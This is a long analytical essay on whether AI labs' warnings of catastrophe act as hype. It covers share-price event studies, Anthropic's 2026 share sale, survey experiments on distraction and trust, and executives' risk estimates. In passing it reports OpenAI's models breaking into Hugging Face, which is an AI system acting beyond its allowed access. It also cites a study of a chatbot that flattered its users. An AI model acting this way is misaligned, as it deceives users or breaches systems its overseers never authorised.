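For most of the period in which critics have made the accusation, researchers couldn't apply this method to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs critics discuss most, because neither was publicly traded. Anthropic's shares began trading only on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Researchers had to use substitutes to study how warnings affected these labs.

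A researcher could instead study the share prices of listed companies that own part of a lab, but the lab is often a small part of the business. Suppose a stake in a lab makes up 5 percent of a listed company's value. A warning that raises the lab's value by 20 percent should then raise the company's shares by only 1 percent. If those shares typically move about 2 percent a day for other reasons, a researcher would need about thirty independent warnings, each with that effect, to detect it reliably. Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell computing power and their own AI products, so a warning may affect their shares through those businesses too.

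Funding rounds put a price on the lab itself, but they happen only every few months. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. Even if warnings had added a tenth to the May 2026 valuation, nobody could separate that from the effect of growing sales.

Employees and early investors sometimes sell their shares privately between funding rounds. These secondary sales can provide more frequent prices, but the sellers may need cash, the company may restrict who can buy, and the parties may agree on a price well before the deal closes. The price in a sale reported the week after a warning could have been set before the warning.

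Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have prices that change from minute to minute. But many of their contracts pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A bet that a lab will be worth more than $1 trillion pays the same whether the lab is worth $1.1 trillion or $2 trillion. If traders already think the bet is almost certain to win, a warning could double the lab's value and barely move the contract's price.

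### What researchers have measured

The closest published research concerns model releases, AI news and the volatility of technology shares. None of it isolates the effect of companies' warnings.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), the economists Andrews and Farboodi studied the yields on US government bonds around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. They chose bonds because the price of a safe bond depends mainly on how much investors value money in the future, while a share price also depends on the company's future profits.

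Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In standard economic theory, a greater fear of extinction or an expectation of much faster growth should instead raise yields. People who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years, or who expect to be rich later, have less reason to save now, so the government has to offer them more interest.

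To check whether this was luck, they repeated their analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Few sets of random dates produced such large falls. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the result was significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not over a window of 30 (p = 0.132). The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, shifted to an earlier arrival of general AI.

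In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, yields would fall this much if the average release cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include both human extinction and an economy so productive that nobody lacks anything. Lower expected growth could explain the fall in yields instead, and the economists also discuss explanations that involve neither growth nor extreme outcomes. For example, AI may enrich people who save much of their income, and their demand for safe bonds would push yields down. None of these explanations suggests that investors became more afraid of extinction when a lab released a better model.

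The economists also looked at the S&P 500 index and at shares in Nvidia, whose chips most labs use. Both mostly moved as they did around random dates. If thirty new models had no clear effect on Nvidia's shares, thirty speeches probably wouldn't either. But this part of the study could have missed a substantial effect, because noise builds up over 61 trading days. With daily noise of 2 percent and independent events, the smallest average effect it could reliably detect is about 8 percent.

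Andrews and Farboodi report a related finding by Björkegren (2026), who built on an earlier version of their paper. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which users can reach only through the company, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This is weak evidence about the effect of warnings. The labs best known for their warnings mostly sell closed models, but open and closed models also differ in who profits from them and how quickly competitors can copy them.

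A study of model releases can't easily be used to measure the effect of warnings, because labs often announce a model and a warning together, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If a lab's value rose after such an announcement, investors could have been responding to the model or the warning.

A researcher could compare launches that came with a warning and launches that didn't. If a lab's value rose 3 percent on average after launches with a warning and 2 percent after the others, the extra point might be the effect of the warnings. But labs have more reason to attach warnings to their most capable models, which investors would value more highly anyway. The comparison would also need many launches, because with 15 of each kind and daily noise of 2 percent, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 2 percentage points or more.

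Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied news about risk instead of launches. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "threat." Shen used a statistical program to sort these articles into recurring themes, matched the themes to seven categories of AI risk, and measured how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected increases in news in each category.

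Only news in the "misinformation" category was reliably related to returns. Each month, Shen ranked companies by how strongly their shares had responded to this news. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, shares in the most responsive fifth earned about half a percentage point more per month than those in the least responsive fifth. Shen suggests that the category measures how clear AI policy is rather than misinformation, because coverage in it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, White House orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The higher returns would then compensate investors for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain.

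The result is also fragile. In the month after Shen ranked the companies by responsiveness, the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank by about 95 percent, leaving little of the difference for which investors were supposedly being paid.

Shen's study did not test warnings of extinction. One of the articles was about a "godfather of AI" who remained worried about human extinction, but the matching procedure gave no weight to the category for AI safety and system failures. Even a positive result would have concerned the average return on shares exposed to such news, not whether a warning raises the share price of the company that gives it.

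In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looked for days between March 2004 and March 2024 when the shares of 15 American companies with an interest in AI all moved unusually far, in either direction. After removing shocks that hit every sector of the economy, Campos-Martins linked the biggest remaining movements to acquisitions, product launches and regulation.

None of the 20 largest shocks fell in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. This is only weak evidence that investors ignored both, because the measure detects AI news poorly. It barely responds to Nvidia's shares, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 isn't on the list either. Campos-Martins also matched events to dates after seeing which dates stood out, and so much happens in technology that almost any date has a launch or an acquisition near it.

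### The Monday after Amodei's essay

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, 2026, when the stock markets were closed. On Monday, shares in companies that supply the AI industry fell around the world. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, and its competitor AMD lost 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Seoul, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell by more than 6 percent and more than 4 percent, respectively. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese article based on CNBC's coverage, also reports that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent in Tokyo.

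These are raw falls, and the abnormal returns depend on how the market moved. The News International reported that the Nasdaq fell 0.5 percent, while CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported a 1 percent fall. If Nvidia's beta were 1.8, its abnormal return would be −2.4 percent using the first figure and −1.5 percent using the second. With daily noise of 2 percent, neither would be statistically significant on its own. Nvidia's fall also pulls down the Nasdaq, because the company is a large part of the index, and this makes the abnormal return look smaller than it was.

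SoftBank's fall is harder to dismiss. Its shares fell sharply two days after Altman agreed with Amodei that AI was dangerous enough to slow down. Even if the Tokyo market had dropped 2 percent and SoftBank's beta were 2, its abnormal return would be −6 percent. SoftBank's other technology investments may have lost value that day, but its share price was among the closest public proxies for OpenAI's value.

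This counts against the advertising version, but less than it seems to, because Amodei was proposing that companies build AI more slowly as well as describing a danger. Investors who thought this would happen had good reason to expect lower chip sales, whatever they believed about the danger. CNBC's explanation was that investors feared how a slowdown would affect the industry and the spread of AI. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction had come out the week before, without a proposal from the companies to slow down. Abnormal returns from September 8 to 11 would therefore be better evidence of how investors respond to warnings alone.

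Not every AI company lost value on September 14. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, and suggested that they could profit by spending less on AI. All three were spending enormous sums on data centres, and if all their rivals slowed down too, they could save money without falling behind. The gains are also the best market evidence for the regulatory version, since all three companies develop AI and a slowdown might protect them from newer competitors, but Roytburg's explanation is simpler and accounts for the same gains. The regulatory version also implies that small AI developers should have lost value relative to large ones, which would be worth checking.

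The choice of window matters here too. Microsoft and Alphabet shares were slightly down before the New York markets opened that morning, so a researcher who ended the window at the opening would have concluded that the warnings hurt them.

A different test could measure how cybersecurity companies' shares moved after the Mythos announcement in April. A fall would suggest that investors expected the model to do the companies' work, and a rise would suggest that they expected frightened customers to buy more protection. Either would be evidence that investors took the model's abilities seriously, but not that the warning had made Anthropic more valuable, because Anthropic had no share price at the time. A researcher could learn more by also measuring how the shares moved after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several hacking tests but went on general release. If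 the shares moved much more after the Mythos announcement, its alarming presentation may have been the reason.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, included a sentence about existential risks to humanity, but many people still wanted to buy the shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced them at $83 each. The planned range had been $70 to $78, and Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the number of shares on offer had risen from 825 million to 980 million. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any share sale in history.

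The shares rose as much as 34 percent at the opening the next day and closed 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | None yet | The prospectus becomes public |
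| November 10 | $70 to $78 expected | The roadshow begins |
| November 18 | $83 offer price | The company sells more shares than planned |
| November 19 | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | US indexes fall to seven-month lows |
| November 20 | About $86 | Asian markets fall by up to 4 percent |
| November 24 | Low of $75.61, $81.91 at the close | AI shares are falling after a scandal at Nvidia |
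| November 30 | Up 15.86 percent, reaching $107 | Rumours of an encryption breakthrough; AI executives call for limits |
| December 4 | High of $124.17, then $114.44 within minutes | The shares are due to join the Nasdaq-100 index |

Investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than it had asked, but the order of events doesn't support attributing this to its warning that its product might destroy humanity. The risk factors had been public for 15 days when Anthropic set the range of $70 to $78, so the bankers who chose the range and the investors they consulted already knew about them. The price then rose above the range during the roadshow, which was mostly optimistic. In the roadshow video, Amodei said that if people handled AI well they could create "an age of miracles," according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said Anthropic had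 to manage the risks carefully, but investors had heard that from him many times.

The larger problem is that nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with a less frightening prospectus. Suppose investors thought Anthropic's growth was worth $90 a share and subtracted $7 for the chance of a catastrophe. The shares would sell for $83, above the expected range, and the warnings would seem to have helped the sale, even though investors' fear of a catastrophe had cost the company about $6.7 billion.

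Investors had ordinary reasons to want Anthropic's shares. The company's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Krudy quotes two professional investors who had ordinary reasons for caution. Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation was too high given the unknowns about competition and the size of the market, and Ken Fisher said buyers often get a better price by waiting. Krudy quotes neither of them on human extinction. Two investors are a small sample, but if the danger were an important selling point, sceptics of the share price would probably have had to address it.

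The first-day rise is even weaker evidence than the offer price. New shares often rise on the first day because companies and their banks tend to sell them for less than the market will pay. The gain also went to buyers rather than to Anthropic, whose commercial interests are at issue. The company sold about 956 million of the shares itself at $83 each, and would have collected roughly $13.6 billion more by charging $97.17. Its founders and employees did become richer on paper through the shares they kept.

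The gain didn't last either. By the second day the shares were at about $86 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On November 24 they closed at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). An analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall "the real price discovery." The prospectus hadn't changed, so anyone who attributes the 17 percent rise to its warnings should also attribute to them the 16 percent fall over the next three trading days.

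Other news can explain much of that fall. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, lists the scandal at Nvidia, investors' worries about debt and spending on data centres, and a new Congress that includes opponents of the centres. He also notes that Anthropic's market value was far below the $2 trillion that people had once anticipated. The sale beat the range Anthropic had set eight days earlier but fell short of those earlier hopes, so whether it counts as a success depends on which expectation it is compared with.

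A comparison over a longer period looks better for the critics. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion in November. Excluding about $79 billion of new money from the sale, its value grew by about 47 percent over six months in which Amodei called for a slowdown and Hubinger publicly discussed the odds of extinction. The warnings plainly didn't ruin Anthropic, but the company also released several models in those months, and its sales were growing so fast that its value would have risen even without the warnings.

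SpaceX, which apparently did not mention the risk of extinction in its prospectus, went public in June at $1.75 trillion, a higher valuation than Anthropic's. Tangermann points out that SpaceX's rocket business makes the two companies hard to compare.

### A warning on a day of rumours

Now that Anthropic has a share price, researchers can study the effect of its warnings directly, but the first obvious test case shows how hard this will be. On November 30, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis again called for limits on AI. That day Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Assuming a beta of 1.5, the abnormal return would be about +13.7 percent, which looks like strong support for the idea that warnings work as advertising.

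But Reuters had reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread rumours that an AI system had found a way to break commonly used encryption. The shares had already risen about 11 percent on the previous trading day, before the executives spoke, so the rumours are a much more likely cause than the call for limits.

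The rumours could support the advertising version. An AI that can break the codes protecting banks and governments is dangerous, and Anthropic's value rose by far more than $100 billion when investors thought it might have one. Tangermann suspects that the publicity alone was enough to cause the rise. But a discovery that the world's cryptographers had missed would also be strong evidence that the AI was capable, and investors would pay for that capability even if it threatened nobody. To separate the effect of danger from the effect of capability, a researcher would need news that made an AI seem more dangerous but no more capable, such as an accident caused by a careless mistake.

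The other obstacle is Anthropic's short trading history. On November 30 its shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few for a useful estimate of beta, and were moving much more than 2 percent a day. If the noise were 8 percent, a single warning would have to move the price by about 22 percent for a researcher to detect it reliably. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports that the shares will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, which will add another confounder because funds that track the index will have to buy them regardless of what Amodei says that week.

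By mid-May 2027, Anthropic's shares will have traded for about 120 days. A researcher could then begin a proper test of whether warnings move the share price, provided they had already published their rules for choosing warnings and left out any that coincide with a launch or a financial report. If OpenAI's share sale happens in 2027, it would improve the test, because the researcher could also check whether one lab's warnings move the other's share price.

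## What warnings do to the public and to customers

One version of the accusation is that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read either such a warning or something else, then asking everyone how much those harms concern them. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups can be attributed to what they read.

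### Headlines about extinction and worries about the present

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. The two political scientists preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

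One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

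The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and adjusted the p-values to allow for that.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
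| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The distraction version predicts that ratings of present harms will fall. Only one rating fell, in the second study, and the drop just missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Judging by that study's unadjusted p-values, any reduction in concern about present harms from extinction headlines was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. The second study still deserves some weight, since a simple average of the two studies' impact results is a drop of about 0.16 points. Participants also considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines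 they had read.

This is the best evidence on the distraction version, and it counts against that version. But Calo argued that attention is finite, and participants who rate each danger separately can give both nine out of ten without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the outcomes, which is closer to Calo's idea, but their main test uses the separate ratings.

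The participants were members of the public who take online surveys, and they read five headlines once. The experiments didn't test journalists, legislators or the foundations that pay for research, and they couldn't reproduce the effect of hearing warnings repeated for years. A review of research on humanlike AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the result as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals from current harms, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues thought distraction most plausible when someone talks abstractly about future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi designed their headlines to emphasise catastrophe, not to play down current harms.

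A researcher could extend the test to legislatures by sending randomly chosen offices a briefing on extinction risk and counting the questions their members ask about bias or surveillance.

### Whether people believe the companies

The regulatory version holds only if warnings persuade somebody. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

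For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and the script became much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounded like a Hollywood movie, so the incident may not fully explain the improvement. Focus groups are also small, and the firm was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules.

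Participants in the first round supported all six rules Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, it weakens the regulatory version, because a company that wants regulation has little need to frighten voters, although it might still want to frighten legislators. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't moved the public to sustained action anyway, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

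Many Americans suspect the companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly to protect the public, and a third didn't know enough to judge. The poll can't show that the 43 percent are right, but it suggests that warnings have done little to make the public trust the industry to write its own rules.

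Direct boasts about AI's power also do badly. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations without naming the speakers. Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created drew 32 percent agreement and 31 percent disagreement. Altman's milder promise of faster scientific progress drew 38 percent agreement, and a senator's statement that AI works against the working man drew 44 percent. Agreeing with a quotation is different from buying a subscription, but a company that wanted to impress voters with its product's power would be choosing an unpopular theme.

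### Product warnings that raised sales

The best-known evidence that warning of a product's dangers can increase its sales comes from studies of cigarettes and artificial sweetener, not AI. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 Israeli smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. Half saw a version that also warned of the risks of smoking. The smokers could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In a second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, with or without a warning, and could buy it either immediately or two weeks later.

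| Average number of packs ordered | With a warning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivered within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, delivered in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, ordered immediately | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

Warnings cut immediate sales but increased sales when the purchase or delivery came some time after the advertisement. Steinhart and colleagues argue that a warning makes people worry about side effects but also makes the advertisement seem more honest. With a delay, they argue, people think less about details such as side effects and more about whether they trust the message. A fourth study, of a hair-loss drug, supported this. Two weeks after seeing the advertisement, men who had read the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 among men who had not.

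This could matter for AI, because a company may sign a large contract months after its managers read about a frightening model. But the evidence is fragile. The four studies had only 255 participants in total, and several key comparisons had p-values of almost exactly 0.05. In the group that ordered 5.16 packs on average, the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few heavy smokers may have produced much of the result. Steinhart and colleagues also described the question to 23 marketing professors, most of whom expected the opposite effect.

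The explanation also fits the advertising version poorly, because in that version buyers take danger as a sign that the product is powerful, whereas these buyers responded to apparent honesty. The theory concerns side effects that people consider secondary, and few buyers would see human extinction that way. Steinhart and colleagues checked in advance that trustworthiness mattered more than side effects to people's judgements of each product.

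### Warnings about AI products

Even the word "AI" can make people less willing to buy consumer goods. In experiments reported by Customer Experience Dive, about 300 people read nearly identical descriptions of a television, which called it either "AI-powered" or "new technology." Those who read "AI-powered" were less willing to buy it. The drop was larger for a car, and one of the researchers, Cicek, said the effect grows with the perceived risk of the product.

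*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic notice that the system was AI had no measurable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly reduced users' trust in the chatbot's performance and their intention to return, which fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations. With a drop of that size, a randomly chosen user who saw no label would be keener to return than a randomly chosen user who saw one about 54% of the time.

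Warnings can also reassure people. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that flagged risks in a chatbot's answers as people read them. Participants came to see the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. Trust did rise in five participants, and four of them linked this to the extension's reassurance or to answers it hadn't flagged. After Anthropic refused to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale in April, a customer might similarly reason that the company withholds dangerous models, so the ones it sells must be safe. Four people are too few to establish that customers think this way.

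None of these labels resembles a chief executive's warning of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi come closer, because their extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. For such warnings to work as advertising, people would also have to think AI more capable of useful work, such as doing their accounts. The public data from Hoes and Gilardi's third study could test this, because all participants also rated AI's capability to produce benefits. If the extinction headlines raised those ratings too, the advertising argument would have its first experimental support. Otherwise, it would have to rely on audiences who think differently from the public.

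### Anthropic's television advertisement

In July 2026 Anthropic put people's fears about AI into a commercial, "There's hope in hard questions," made by the agency Mother London. It opens on a burning house. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes the images that follow, including facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones. Voices ask whether anyone can trust AI and who will "hit the brakes." About halfway through, the voices turn to hopes, such as AI that helps someone be a better teacher or cures diseases.

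Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presents the film as part of a project to collect the public's questions and report on what the company does about them. Anthropic had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 users of Claude. On the campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, a speaker who waited six years for a chronic illness to be diagnosed asks whether AI could make diagnosis quicker.

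Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, wrote of Anthropic's ad that he "thought this was satire." TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* found YouTube comments ranging from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen," as well as several from people who just wanted more access to Claude Fable. An Instagram user quoted in Fast Company's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* explicitly accused Anthropic of hype, writing that "the gloom and doom from the first half is Claude's business model." People who comment on ads are an unusual sample, and their comments don't show whether anyone bought a subscription.

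The commercial is the clearest case of an AI company paying to put danger in front of customers, so critics can fairly cite it. It shows that Anthropic's marketers thought they could use fear of AI, but they used it to present Anthropic as the company that takes people's worries seriously. Nobody in the film suggests that Claude must be good at office work because it could cause a catastrophe. The film also doesn't fit well with the claim that warnings distract from present harms, since its voices ask about losing jobs and the wider campaign covers data centres and children.

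Fast Company's Jeff Beer found the idea grating because the questions came from one of the companies advancing the technology. Anthropic had done better earlier in the year with commercials that mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in its chatbot. Those commercials, which won a Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, also presented Anthropic as the better company, but without images of tombstones.

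### Trust while the warnings grew

Polls from 2026 mostly show that the public is wary of AI but uses it more and more. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of American adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6 to 11 percent over two years. Euronews reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI (*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, 2026).

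Investors such as Gavin Baker blame executives' warnings for this hostility, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted calmer language for much the same reason. Yet opinion of AI improved around the time of the year's most prominent warnings. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 percent unfavourably in September. In the first days of October, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, the figures were 46 and 45 percent. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the rise in favourable views is within the margin of error and the fall in unfavourable views is slightly outside it.

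That doesn't mean the warnings helped. Almost everyone in the country was exposed to the same news at once, so there is no comparison group. At the same time, employers were blaming layoffs on AI, towns were fighting data centres, and more people were finding chatbots useful. Public opinion can also affect the warnings, because executives who read bad polls may change what they say, as OpenAI's apparently did in the spring.

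Comparing companies is a little more informative than following one trend. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a May ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands. Anthropic is the company best known for warnings, so its higher rank fits the theory that warnings win trust. But Anthropic had also just defied the Trump administration over surveillance and weapons, and OpenAI's chatbot is far more famous, so it may attract more dislike. Axios attributes some of Americans' apprehension to executives' predictions about jobs, and Amodei's predictions have been among the gloomiest.

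Public hostility may hurt the companies more through politics than through lost subscriptions. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) suggested that consumer sentiment could strengthen opposition to data centres, and noted that 48 projects worth more than $150 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025. It is unclear how much of that opposition began with fear of AI rather than fear of higher electricity bills.

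### An experiment on four audiences

A warning can make a company money even if it repels the public. Suppose a lab earns $80 of every $100 from businesses and $20 from consumers. If a warning reduces sales to consumers by 10 percent and raises sales to businesses by 3 percent, the lab loses $2 and gains $2.40, a net increase of 40 cents. A poll would still show that the warning repelled the public.

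Gioino argues that Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk led engineers, corporate buyers and investors to trust the company, because they took it as a sign of diligence, while the general public heard only that AI was unsafe. She doesn't test this, and she suspects that the engineers, buyers and investors would have trusted Anthropic anyway.

An experiment could find out by giving each audience a choice with something at stake.

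| Audience | What they choose |
|---|---|
| The public | A month of the company's chatbot, or cash |
| Business customers | Which supplier gets a paid trial |
| Recruits | Whether to apply, and the lowest salary they would accept |
| Investors | How much of a real sum to put into the company's shares |

Within each audience, researchers would randomly assign people to first read independent test results showing what the company's model can do, a warning from its chief executive, both, or neither. The advertising version predicts that reading the warning alone will raise people's estimates of the model's ability and what they will pay for it, and that the warning will add little for people who also read the test results.

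Another group would read the same warning from a scientist who has no stake in the company. If the scientist's warning increases sales as much as the chief executive's does, buyers are probably responding to the danger. If only the chief executive's warning increases sales, buyers are probably rewarding the company for its candour. Half of the participants should make their choice two weeks after reading, in case Steinhart and colleagues were right about delay.

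The public would be easy to study. A researcher would need about 700 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the chatbot-label experiment (0.15 standard deviations). Corporate buyers are harder to recruit, and with 100 in each group, the researcher could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Asking each buyer to choose one supplier from each of ten pairs, with the warnings assigned at random, would make somewhat smaller effects detectable.

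The labs could run a more realistic version themselves. Advertisers often show a commercial in some cities but not others, then compare sales. If Anthropic tested its July commercial, which showed a burning house, in this way, it already knows whether the commercial increased subscriptions.

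## Whether people with nothing to sell say the same

If commercial interest produces the warnings about AI, people who profit from AI should give stronger warnings than people who don't, and they should have started when they began to profit. But if professors fear AI about as much as chief executives do, and the executives feared it before they had companies, profit isn't needed to explain the executives' fear. It might still explain why they talk about it so much.

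### Executives who profit from AI but play down the danger

Many people who make money from AI dismiss the idea that it could kill everyone. *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), gathers remarks from leaders of the largest technology companies.

| Executive | How the company profits from AI today | Statement |
|---|---|---|
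| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Sells AI software and computing power; owns part of OpenAI | 2023: "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Uses AI in its apps and advertising | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Sells computing power; owns part of Anthropic | 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
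| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Sells chips to most labs | 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.)

Huang's remark is the hardest one for the advertising version of the hype hypothesis to explain. If talk of catastrophe persuades investors to put more money into AI, Huang has as much reason to frighten people as Amodei does, because the labs spend much of that money on Nvidia's chips.

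Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have different interests from a frontier lab. The export controls that Amodei wants would cost Nvidia sales. Meta has released models for anyone to download, which a licensing system would make difficult. If warnings raise the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon can profit without giving any themselves. The regulatory version implies only that the leading labs would gain from strict rules, so it can explain why the labs warn and these companies don't.

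Google is a better test, because it employs both executives who warn and executives who don't. According to a record kept by the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company do not. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy and said it could be "terribly destructive." Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out." Google's commercial interest can't easily explain both statements, but a difference in the two men's beliefs could. However, they also speak to different audiences, and Pichai told CBS in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

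Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. In 2014 he invited Musk to dinner to persuade him that his public warnings made little sense. Lovely quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote of the dinner that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

### What researchers say about extinction

The best-known individual estimates don't rise with the speaker's financial stake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities that prominent people have put on an AI catastrophe. Amodei gives 10 to 25 percent and Musk 10 to 30 percent, while Bengio, a professor, gives 20 percent and Hinton 10 to 20 percent. Yudkowsky (above 95 percent) and Hendrycks (above 80 percent), who both work at nonprofits, give some of the highest figures. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the head of his own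 AI company, gives the lowest, under 0.01 percent.

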